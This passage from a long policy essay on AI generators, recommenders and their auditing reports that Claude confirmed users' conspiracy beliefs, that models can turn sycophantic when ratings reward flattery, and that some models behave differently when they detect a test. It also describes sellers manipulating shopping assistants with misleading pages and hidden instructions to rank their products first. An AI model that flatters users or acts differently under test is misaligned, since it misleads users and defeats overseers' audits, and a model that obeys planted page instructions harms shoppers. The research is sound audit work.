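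These rates are high, but a user can try again. If each violent video had an independent 4.9 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting one. The prompt check would lower those odds, though a user who learned from each refusal could raise them.

Outside tests were less favorable. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Its analysts asked Sora for videos of 20 false claims that had recently spread, leaving out those about named public officials. Sora made 16 of the videos, 11 on the first request and five after one or two rewordings. One showed an election official in Moldova destroying ballots, and another showed a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing a boycott of the Super Bowl.

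The two sets of results are compatible. OpenAI measured how often its software caught videos in categories such as nudity and violence, which a classifier can often recognize from the frames. A fake news broadcast may look harmless, and the software would need information about what really happened in Moldova to flag it. OpenAI concedes in its document that classifiers cannot easily detect some deceptive content because it depends so heavily on context.

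NewsGuard's test also contains some evidence in OpenAI's favor. On October 10, a request for "Ukraine's wartime chief" produced a man resembling President Zelensky, even though Sora blocked requests that named him. The same request failed on several accounts on October 15 and 16. If OpenAI had fixed the gap, the fix applied to all users at once.

Checks at creation mattered even more because OpenAI lost control of a clip once someone downloaded it. A free online tool removed Sora's watermark in about four minutes. Rubinson and Chomnalez also found three Sora videos, supposedly of police pepper-spraying protesters, that drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok with the watermark still on them. Removing those clips from Sora's feed would have done little to reduce their views on other platforms.

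Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) reports that Sora 2 failed to block harmful videos both at creation and in the feed. Researchers from Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate abuses, set up accounts as teenagers and made 22 harmful videos, including school-shooting roleplay and a girl snorting a painkiller. The feed recommended antisemitic and violent clips within minutes of sign-up. Ekō does not say how many attempts it made, so its findings do not show how often the safeguards fail. But Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, also judged Sora's safety systems significantly weaker than ChatGPT's, even on teen accounts.

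The early checks stopped some harmful videos and missed many others. These tests can't easily show whether the checks made Sora safer than a feed of filmed videos, since none of the tests included one. Sora also made some harmful content easier to produce. A false story about immigration officers detaining a toddler had first spread with a blurry, cropped photograph, and Sora's version looked more realistic. A fair test would have to compare the number of clips Sora blocked with the number that nobody would have made without it.

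OpenAI announced Sora's closure in March 2026, a day after publishing a post about strengthening its protections. The closure is poor evidence that those protections had failed. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) gives commercial reasons, chiefly that Sora used a lot of scarce computing power while OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products. The app and its feed closed on April 26, but TechInformed reported that developers would be able to keep using the video model in their own products until September 24, about five months later.

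### Grok's images on X

Around the start of 2026, users of X began replying to photographs of women, and some of children, with requests that Grok undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok edited many of the pictures as asked and posted the results as public replies. xAI, which developed Grok, also owned X at the time. Users requested the edits and the original photographs were other people's, but xAI's model generated the new images and xAI's own account published them.

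X first restricted these requests to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X in January 2026. The European Commission opened one the same month and extended an existing inquiry into X's recommender, so it was examining Grok and the recommender together.

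OpenAI's argument about Sora also applies to Grok. xAI's model generated every image, so xAI could have refused every request before an image existed, but that control protects people only if the company uses it.

### Writing for AI search

An assistant that searches the web relies on outside writers again. When someone asks for a good office chair, a search system finds relevant pages, and the model reads a few of them and writes an answer. A chair company that wants to appear in that answer can rewrite its pages to suit the model. This practice is called generative engine optimization, and it is the successor to search engine optimization.

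*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2026) divides generative engine optimization into two parts. The first is getting the search system to pick a page, which writers do by producing text that resembles the many ways a customer might phrase the question. The second is using the page's text to change the model's description of the product. Firms that sell this service write many posts, place them on sites that assistants often cite, such as Reddit, and repeatedly query the live assistants to see which posts worked.

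This is a supply response like a YouTube creator's, except that the writers themselves chose the metric, which is mentions and citations. The assistant's developer may be trying only to give good answers.

Some writers have gone beyond promotion. Wen, Zhang and colleagues cite a Microsoft report about links labeled "Summarize with AI" that contained hidden instructions to recommend particular companies. They also cite a 2026 incident in China in which assistants allegedly recommended low-quality or nonexistent products.

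In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage such rewriting could do. They wrote 600 shopping queries covering six kinds of product, from baby monitors to office chairs, and used ChatGPT's shopping tool to collect candidate products and web pages about them. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, listed each shopper's firm requirements and preferences and assessed how well each product met them. For each query, the researchers picked three products that were not the best match. They then rewrote a single page from one product's seller and left the other pages truthful.

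They tested 22 kinds of rewriting, built from seven techniques. Three techniques change the content by claiming a feature the product lacks, hiding a limitation, or adding irrelevant praise. Two make the claims look better supported, for instance by presenting the seller's page as an independent buyer's guide. The last two target the model by repeating the shopper's words prominently or telling AI assistants to rank the product first. Eight of the 22 kinds imitated documents that a seller might publish, such as a list of frequently asked questions.

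The table shows how often the chosen product reached the assistant's top three, first with a truthful page in the same format and then on average across those eight variants.

| Model | Truthful page (%) | Misleading page (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.1 | 78.3 |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6 | 72.6 |

The largest rise for any single variant was 83.2 percentage points, with the flawed product going from 12.7 to 95.9 percent with Devstral and a page that used all seven techniques. The average rises of 68 to 78 points are a better guide to the overall effect.

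With a misleading page, the assistants' first-ranked product broke one of the shopper's firm requirements in 73 to 91 percent of cases. Even with a truthful page, this happened in 17 to 41 percent of cases. For the three smaller models, the top three still included a best-matching product nearly as often with a misleading page as with a truthful one. A shopper who compared all three suggestions could therefore often have found a good product, but someone who bought the first would usually have got one that didn't meet their requirements.

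When Gemma's answer acknowledged the product's shortcoming, the product still reached the top three 59 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent when the answer overlooked the shortcoming.

The best defense was to make the models list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking anything. This cut Qwen's rate from 78.3 to 39.1 percent, but left Gemma's at 49.9 and Devstral's at 73.2. Telling the models to ignore instructions hidden in web pages hardly helped, because most of the misleading pages contained no instructions, only false or incomplete claims like those in some advertisements aimed at people.

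Real sellers would probably have less success. In the experiment, the search system had already found the misleading page, while a real seller would have to compete for that place. Only one seller cheated at a time, and if several did, some of their advantages might cancel out. Another language model wrote the misleading pages and most of the answer key, although people checked 60 of the cases. The researchers did not test the largest commercial assistants. Still, the rise was about 70 points, so even a much smaller effect could matter.

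This is a clear exception to the concentration claim. The assistant's weights stay the same, while thousands of sellers try to change its answers from outside. But the answers may give successful sellers more influence than a search page would. Wen, Zhang and colleagues argue that people who see a list of results can compare competing sources, whereas an assistant has already chosen among them. A seller who discovers how to sway one popular assistant's answers can reach everyone who asks it a similar question.

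### Creators who switch to AI

Creators can also use a language model themselves and post the result on an ordinary platform. In *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) model which creators would do this. They measure content with a single number that combines quality and quantity, and each creator's share of a topic's audience equals their share of its content. Making content by hand takes effort, more for some creators than others, while using AI takes none. The AI's output depends on how much human work it had to learn from. If people have made *s* units, each AI user gets *αs*^*β* units, where *α* and *β* describe how good the AI is.

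If *s* is 100, *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, an AI user gets about 10 units. A creator who makes 10 units by hand could switch to AI, keep nearly the same audience and save all that effort, but one who makes 40 units would lose most of her audience by switching.

Yao, Li and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the creators who need the most effort to produce content switch to AI, while the most efficient ones keep creating their own work. More switch as the AI improves or as the number of creators grows faster than the audience. In simulations, better AI reduced the total amount of human work, but the people who remained produced and earned more on average. The researchers call this outlook promising, though it is more so for the creators who stay than for those who are pushed out.

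When creators divide their effort among several topics, there may be no stable outcome. In one example, creator A switches to AI, and creator B responds to the tougher competition by making less. A's AI then has less human work to learn from and gets worse, so A goes back to working by hand. That makes AI attractive to B, and the cycle starts again.

The model is a theory about incentives and leaves out ranking by engagement and tricks for gaming the system. It suggests that variety could fall even while the number of accounts stays the same, because creators who all ask the same AI for ideas are less independent than those who work alone.

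### Rankers that favor AI-written text

Creators may have another reason to use AI because some rankers seem to place AI-written text above human-written text, a tendency researchers call source bias. In *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias in User, Data, and Recommender System*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite Amazon descriptions of health, beauty and sports products without changing their meaning, then gave recommenders both versions of every product. With ChatGPT's rewrites, the AI version ranked higher on average in 21 of the 24 combinations of recommender, text-reading model and product category.

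The human judges, by contrast, looked at 50 examples from each category and were about equally inclined to buy from either description. The sample was small and the judges were the researchers' colleagues, but the result suggests that the bias came from the rankers, not from what shoppers wanted. A seller could then gain an audience by rewriting a description, without improving the product or even making it sound more appealing to people.

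Zhou and colleagues also simulated recommenders training on the resulting clicks. The preference for AI text grew with each round and emerged in a category where the recommenders had not shown it at first. In the main simulation, users looked only at the top result, which exaggerates how much a ranking reinforces itself, but three other models of clicking gave similar results.

These findings may not apply to large platforms today. Older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did the rewriting, and the recommenders used only product descriptions, whereas a real shopping site also has data on prices, sales and returns. The size of the bias varied considerably with the rewriting model, so newer models could produce more or less of it.

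Platforms can also generate text for their own recommenders. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (Ziv, Unger and Geva, 2026) uses TripAdvisor hotel reviews to study two sources of AI-written text. Guests might use AI to polish their reviews, or the platform might generate reviews from guests' numerical ratings and train its recommender on them. Recommenders trained on either kind did better than those trained without reviews, but those trained on human reviews did best, even when they later had to handle AI-written ones.

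The platform could improve its artificial reviews by choosing an encouraging, constructive or critical tone. Travelers might never see these reviews, but the tone would affect which hotels they saw. The platform would be generating text to select hotels better, and an outsider who examined only the hotel pages would not know the text existed.

Herlihy, Xi and their colleagues at Pinterest (2025) warn in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* that combining generative models with rankers can cause harm even when nobody intends it. One of their concerns is "sanitization", which can arise when a user's input doesn't fit the designer's goals or the patterns the model has learned. They add that efforts to prevent harm can also cause it.

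### What a change of metric would change

The same item can be generated in one step and selected in another. When someone downloaded a Sora clip and posted it on TikTok, content that OpenAI had generated became an ordinary upload for TikTok, which had no access to the prompt.

One way to find the optimization pressure in a mixed product is to ask what would happen if the company changed its metric. If OpenAI had doubled the weight of remixes in Sora's ranking, the ranking would have changed at once, and users would probably have changed their prompts within days. The video model would have stayed the same unless OpenAI also trained it on remixes. People would still have done most of the adapting, so the concentration claim fits a feed like Sora's only slightly better than it fits YouTube. It would fit much better if the company trained the video model on viewers' reactions or had software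 write the prompts too.

A company can check content before it is finished only if it runs the generator. OpenAI could refuse a Sora prompt because its own model generated the video. When a creator makes a video with another company's tool and uploads it to YouTube, YouTube receives a finished file and has no prompt to refuse. Ordinary feeds could therefore fill up with generated content without their owners gaining this early control.

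## What outsiders can inspect in each kind of system

Anyone can watch a public YouTube video and often see how many views it has, but only YouTube knows which viewers it recommended the video to, and why. Anyone can ask an assistant a question and read the answer, but outsiders cannot read its answers to other people. Whether generated content is easier to audit, which is the first half of the accountability claim, depends on whether the auditor wants to know what a system would do or what it has done.

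### Test accounts and donated feeds

The simplest way to audit a recommender is with test accounts. A researcher creates accounts that differ in one respect, such as the age given at sign-up, has them all watch the same things, and compares what the platform recommends. If each group has enough accounts to rule out chance, any difference must come from how the platform treats the two ages. Ekō's researchers used a basic version of this method when they joined Sora as teenagers.

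No real person chooses what a test account watches, so an account that always clicks on the top recommendation might reach extreme videos that few people find that way. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites studies of YouTube which found that people often reached politically extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than through recommendations.

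Data donation avoids this problem because real users hand over what a platform showed them. They can download their own records or install a browser extension that copies the posts on their screen. The feeds are real, but they come only from people willing to share them, and a browser extension cannot record what someone reads in a phone app.

### Comparing Twitter's ranking with a plain timeline

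Milli and colleagues combined donated feeds with a survey. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed an extension that copied the first ten tweets in their personalized timeline. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's API, which lets outside software request data, to fetch the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

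The table shows how the personalized timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings usually vary).

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
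| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the typical tweet in the personalized timeline angrier than about 68 percent of those in the chronological one.

Overall, people said they slightly preferred the tweets Twitter picked for them, but they liked its political picks less than the political tweets in the plain timeline. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the personalized timeline kept people on the site longer.

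The researchers also re-sorted about 20 tweets for each person by whether the person wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A platform that ranked tweets by users' stated wishes instead of engagement might therefore give them a calmer feed with fewer opposing views.

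Because the study compared two timelines at a single moment, it probably missed part of the ranking's effect. If the ranking had already led people to write angrier tweets, the chronological timeline would contain those tweets too. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Parts of the study would now be harder to repeat. Twitter (now X) withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and researchers' access to data.

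### Changing the feed without the platform's help

Milli and colleagues asked people how individual tweets made them feel. Researchers have to change a feed to learn its effects over a week or more. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change feeds on X. *Science* published a later version in 2025.

The extension intercepted each participant's personalized feed before it appeared and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a language model checked political posts for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers counted a post as polarizing if it contained at least four of the eight. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

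The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension then moved polarizing posts far down the feed for a random group. In the other, with 529 people, it added polarizing posts. The researchers had to take these from other participants' feeds because they had no access to X's full stock of posts.

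Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with people whose feeds were unchanged, those who saw fewer polarizing posts felt 2.1 points warmer (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years' change in hostility between American parties, which seems large for one week. Both confidence intervals nearly reach zero, and the study did not test how long the effects lasted.

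Participants also reported about 5 points less anger while reading the calmer feed and 5 points more while reading the more hostile one. These differences did not appear in the survey at the end. Nearly three-quarters said they had not noticed any change in their experience, so few were likely to be giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

This is good evidence that polarizing posts affect how readers feel about the other party, but it does not show that X's engagement metric caused readers to see those posts. In the same data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but polarizing political posts got no more than moderate ones. That is hard to reconcile with the extra hostility that Milli and colleagues found in Twitter's rankings, although they measured hostility differently and collected their data 17 months earlier.

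*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that tested X's actual ranking. X let users choose between a personalized feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay with it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

Some participants had been using the chronological feed before the study. Among them, those who switched to the personalized feed moved to the right on several questions compared with those who stayed:

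- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

People who switched the other way, from the personalized feed to the chronological one, showed no significant change in their political views. Neither switch affected how people felt about the opposing party.

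Posts donated by some participants helped explain the difference. They ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed, then uploaded the results. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the personalized feeds and 14.6 percent of the chronological ones, while posts from news organizations made up 11.3 percent of the personalized feeds and 26.7 percent of the chronological ones. People who switched to the personalized feed also began following more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people who leave the personalized feed still see posts from the accounts it led them to follow.

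An auditor who only turned the ranking off would have missed all this. An earlier study by academics working with Meta turned it off on Facebook and Instagram and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. People who had already chosen the chronological feed may also have been unusual in ways the researchers could not measure, which could explain part of the difference.

Gauthier and colleagues note that X could have changed its ranking during the study without their knowing. They also compared X's whole ranking system with none, so they cannot say how much of the effect came from the engagement metric. Isolating the metric's effect would require changing the metric alone, for instance by changing the value of a reply. X can do that on its live feed, but outsiders can do it only in a simulation, such as the exposure game that Hron and colleagues proposed for audits.

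### Asking for the platform's own data

Researchers can also obtain data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's rulebook for online platforms. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide data for research on systemic risks, such as harm to public debate or to children's mental health.

Researchers can get one of the two kinds of access, to public data such as posts and their likes, by applying to the platform. The European Commission (2025) says they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data, and take only what they need. In the first year, platforms stalled some requests and supplied data of uneven quality, according to a policy paper from Germany's Weizenbaum Institute.

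The Commission has since ruled that X broke the public-data rule. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission found that X had set restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews, imposed tight quotas and blocked independent access, including scraping (automatic copying of public pages). The Commission also confirmed that platforms may not ban scraping by contract or use prices to restrict research.

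Researchers who want a platform's internal data apply to a national regulator, which vets them and decides whether to request the data from the platform. Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reported that this route opened on October 29, 2025. It covers users' recommendation histories and internal documents. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* also lists the results of platforms' tests of their algorithms. If those include A/B tests that changed one part of a ranking for randomly chosen users, researchers could at last see evidence of what a metric causes. A short A/B test would still miss most of the supply response.

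Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, because researchers can hardly request data they don't know exist. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, platforms can suggest how researchers should get access, but the regulator decides.

Regulators had received 49 applications through the internal route by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained any data. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one of the first decisions, a rejection, and where the applicants thought they had gone wrong.

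Successful applicants will still depend on the companies to produce the data honestly. Victor Alamercery, who works on the law at the Commission, told a meeting in Paris that researchers would need to check internal data against other sources. Alliancy lists advertising archives, transparency reports and court documents among the possible sources.

### Questioning an assistant

An auditor can run an experiment on an assistant without the developer's help. For example, she could ask it to assess a business plan and say that she wrote it, then send the same plan and say that a rival wrote it. If the praise is consistently warmer when she says the plan is hers, the change in wording must have caused the difference. She could not run the same experiment on a YouTube creator, who cannot forget a video and make it again for a different audience.

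An outsider can also send the same questions to successive versions of a model, as Kowal and colleagues did with a year of Gemini Pro releases, if the developer still offers the old ones. With an open model such as Llama, anyone with enough computing power can keep a copy, examine its internal calculations, and retrain it, which outsiders usually cannot do with a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

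Assistants usually choose their words partly at random, so a single reply is weak evidence of how a model tends to behave. If a model flatters the user in 30 percent of its replies to some prompt, a tester who sends the prompt once has a 70 percent chance of missing the flattery. Sending it ten times reduces that chance to about 3 percent.

Measuring a change between versions takes many more replies. Suppose an update raises the rate of flattery from 10 to 15 percent. The auditor would need nearly 700 replies from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the usual statistical threshold. Software can collect those in an afternoon, which is far easier than recruiting hundreds of people to install an extension.

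Making the test resemble ordinary use is harder. An auditor who connects to a model through an API may not get the same system prompt as someone using the company's app. The app may also draw on months of saved conversations, which a new test account lacks. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

A developer can change a hosted assistant without telling anyone. OpenAI's overnight fix to ChatGPT's system prompt, for instance, made any audit from the day before outdated. X can also change its ranking without telling anyone, so audits of both kinds of system have this problem.

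Some tests are possible only inside the company, such as OpenAI's test of Sora's checks, because outsiders had only the finished app.

Experiments with prompts can show which words in a question lead to a bad reply, but not why training produced a model that responds that way. To show that thumbs-up ratings had made an assistant sycophantic, an auditor would need to compare two models whose training differed only in those ratings. Williams and colleagues could train models on chosen feedback because they used small open models, but only OpenAI could make that comparison for ChatGPT.

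### How many users an auditor would have to imitate

Williams and colleagues trained a model that encouraged harmful behavior only among the 2 percent of simulated users who rewarded it. An auditor who tested that model with one ordinary profile would probably see nothing wrong.

Suppose she instead draws *n* profiles at random from the model's users. If a share *p* of users would receive the bad behavior, the chance that her sample includes at least one of them is

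1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 0.95 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which she then rounds up.

| Share of users affected | Profiles needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 |

When the affected share of users, *p*, is small, the auditor needs about 3 divided by *p* profiles. The auditor needs more if the behavior is also intermittent. For example, if 2 percent of users are affected but receive it in only 30 percent of replies, testing one reply per profile finds it 0.6 percent of the time, and the auditor needs 498 profiles instead of 149.

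An auditor can use software to send 30,000 prompts, but someone then has to identify the harmful replies. Suppose an automatic checker catches every harmful reply and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In the sample of 29,956, it would flag about three harmful replies and 300 harmless ones. People would have to read them all, and might still disagree about which were harmful. For example, if an assistant tells a woman she is right to leave her husband, whether that is good advice or flattery may depend on facts she didn't mention.

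The calculation also holds only if the auditor can draw profiles from the assistant's real users. She can't do that without the developer's help, so she has to invent them. Even a million tests might miss the behavior if she guesses wrong about which users are at risk, but if she guesses correctly, she can test only those profiles and find it in a few tries.

Personalized feeds, like assistants, are hard to inspect with test accounts. But many people may see the same video, and if one of them sends a researcher the link, the researcher can watch it too. A harmful reply from an assistant may exist in only one conversation, and the person who received it may have liked it and so have no reason to report it.

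### What developers find in their own logs

The developer of an assistant already has its users' conversations, so it doesn't need to invent users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Researchers looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that the conversations might lead people to believe false things, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. In one severe pattern, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In another, people asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent its words unchanged.

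To protect users' privacy, the researchers had models do most of the reading. A small version of Claude first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Models then grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual chats.

| What the models looked for | Share of conversations |
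|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that such a distortion had actually happened | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| A severely vulnerable user | about 0.3% |

An outsider would need a random sample of about 3,900 conversations for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the kind in the first row. The rates also varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, so an audit that used mostly technical questions would find very few such conversations.

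The study also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This is some of the best evidence that real users reward the kind of reply that Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded. Sharma and colleagues point out that the ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide. They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

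In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out that month, but the researchers do not attribute the increase to them. The people giving ratings might have changed, or users might have come to trust AI more.

The rarest results deserve the most caution. The rating model came within one level of human raters on over 95 percent of test conversations, but a one-level error could mean rating a moderate conversation severe. If the model wrongly rated 0.05 percent of conversations severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent it rated severe. The researchers could also have missed real cases, because the first filter removed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and they could see regret only if a user expressed it in the same chat.

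Outsiders can check only part of this work. The researchers published the instructions they gave the rating models, so another developer could run the same test on its own logs. They released no raw conversations, for good privacy reasons, so people without access to Anthropic's data cannot repeat the analysis. Anthropic's account is more believable because it published unflattering results about its own product, but the company still decides what to study and what to release. Facebook's internal findings about its 2018 ranking change, by contrast, reached the public through the press.

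### Outside audits of ChatGPT

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings the assistant under some of the Digital Services Act's strictest rules. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that OpenAI must hire an outside auditor every year and open data to vetted researchers. The company must also assess risks to minors, elections and users' mental well-being. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* gives January 2027 as the deadline.

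The list of risks does not name sycophancy, but a chatbot that confirms people's delusions would plausibly threaten their mental well-being. A chatbot that argues for a political party could affect an election. Only the developer now holds the data on either problem, but vetted researchers might eventually have a legal way to request it.

These rules apply to ChatGPT's search function, so their reach is uncertain. OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly search users in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that these are only some of ChatGPT's users. Someone who asks ChatGPT about her marriage may never trigger a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission's supervision to answer many of the open questions over the coming months. The Commission is also reviewing which services the law covers and, according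 to *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (The Brussels Times, 2026), aims to finish by November 2027.

Existing audits of large platforms suggest that yearly reports will answer only some of these questions. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) says that the reports measure companies against the risks named in the law and do not establish whether users are safe. But the reports can draw attention to new problems, such as unhealthy relationships with chatbots, which Google added as a risk in its latest assessment. Auditors can also disagree with the companies that pay them. One rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to verify visitors' ages.

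### Comparing the two kinds of audit

| | Recommender | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What anyone can see | Public items, often with counts of likes or views | Replies to their own prompts |
| What users can share | Their own feeds | Their own conversations |
| What only the company can see in full | Who saw each item, why it ranked where it did, and the results of internal tests | Everyone's conversations, the rewards used in training, and unreleased versions |
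| What outsiders can show by experiment | How a feed or a type of post affects people who agree to take part | How a change in the prompt affects the reply |
| What usually needs the company's help | Testing a different metric on the live feed | Testing a different reward in the company's own model |

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a system encourages teenagers to crash diet. On a video platform, she can find and watch videos that promote crash dieting, set up test accounts posing as teenagers, and ask real teenagers to donate their feeds. She can estimate how often the videos appear, but only the company that runs the platform has the data to count how many teenagers have been shown them.

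An outside researcher can pose as a teenager and ask an assistant about dieting in a thousand different ways. This will show her what the assistant tends to say much better than test accounts could show her what a feed tends to display. But there is no public collection of replies to search, so she is less likely than with a feed to find harmful content she did not think to ask for. To find out what the assistant has told real teenagers, she needs either their conversations or the developer's logs.

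The first half of the accountability claim therefore holds for controlled tests, where an assistant is clearly easier to study than a feed. It does not hold for ordinary use, because at least some of what a recommender shows people is already public, while conversations with an assistant are private. If regulators give vetted researchers useful data about those conversations, assistants could become easier to audit in ordinary use too. As of May 2026, no researcher had received internal data this way, even from the social media platforms that the law had covered from the start.

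## Who is responsible for selected content and for generated content

The second half of the accountability claim is that removing human creators makes responsibility easier to assign. The argument for it is that the victim of an assistant's false reply already knows which product wrote it, while the victim of a false video posted by a creator may have trouble finding out who made it.

A court can agree that a company wrote a harmful statement and still award the victim nothing. It can also award damages that the company pays without changing its product. Several rulings in 2026 show how much these outcomes can differ.

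### Section 230

The main obstacle to suing an American platform over a user's post is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The Act defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. If a Facebook user posts a lie about a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the user but usually not Facebook.

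The words "in part" mean that a post can have more than one provider. A platform loses its protection if it helped develop the post, but almost any platform helps a little, if only by supplying a text box. Courts therefore look for a material contribution to whatever makes the content illegal. For example, if a landlord's ad unlawfully excludes tenants of some races, the website that ran it contributed to the illegality if it required every landlord to list the races they would accept, but not if it only corrected the ad's spelling.

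American courts have mostly treated recommending content as publishing it rather than creating it. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's survey of the cases, cites a 2019 ruling that protected Facebook when its algorithms suggested content from Hamas. In *Dyroff*, decided the same year, a mother had sued a website over her son's death after an illegal drug sale on the site. The appeals court that covers California protected the website, even though its features had recommended groups to users and sent them notifications.

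The appeals court that covers Pennsylvania took a different view in 2024, in a case about a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's feed showed to a child. It held that Section 230 did not protect the recommendation because TikTok's selection of videos was the company's own expression. Platforms had already argued, with some success at the Supreme Court, that the Constitution protects their curation as expression, so it is awkward for them to call a feed other people's speech when they invoke Section 230. But publishers have always chosen what to print and where to put it, so Section 230 would protect very little if choosing content counted as creating it.

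### Two rulings on scam ads

On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for Northern California ruled on two lawsuits against Meta over nearly identical frauds. In both, scammers ran ads on Facebook and Instagram that led people into WhatsApp groups, where the scammers urged them to buy a cheap Chinese stock. In this kind of fraud, known as a pump-and-dump scheme, the victims' purchases push up the price, the scammers' associates sell their shares, and the price collapses.

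The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* were financial professionals whose identities scammers had stolen. Someone posing as John Suddeth, who works in investment in Florida, told a WhatsApp group to buy shares in Pheton Holdings. The company lost about 90 percent of its market value within minutes. The plaintiffs argued that Meta had helped develop the scammers' ads by amplifying them, because its software decides who sees each ad in order to maximize reach and engagement.

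Seeborg dismissed the case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), calling the amplification theory "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". The scammers alone had decided to use the advisers' likenesses and invent their endorsements. Meta's delivery tools may well have helped the fraud succeed, but they were content-neutral, like the features in *Dyroff*.

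In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who had lost money on shares in China Liberal Education Holdings alleged that scammers had used three of Meta's advertising tools.

| Tool | What it does, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
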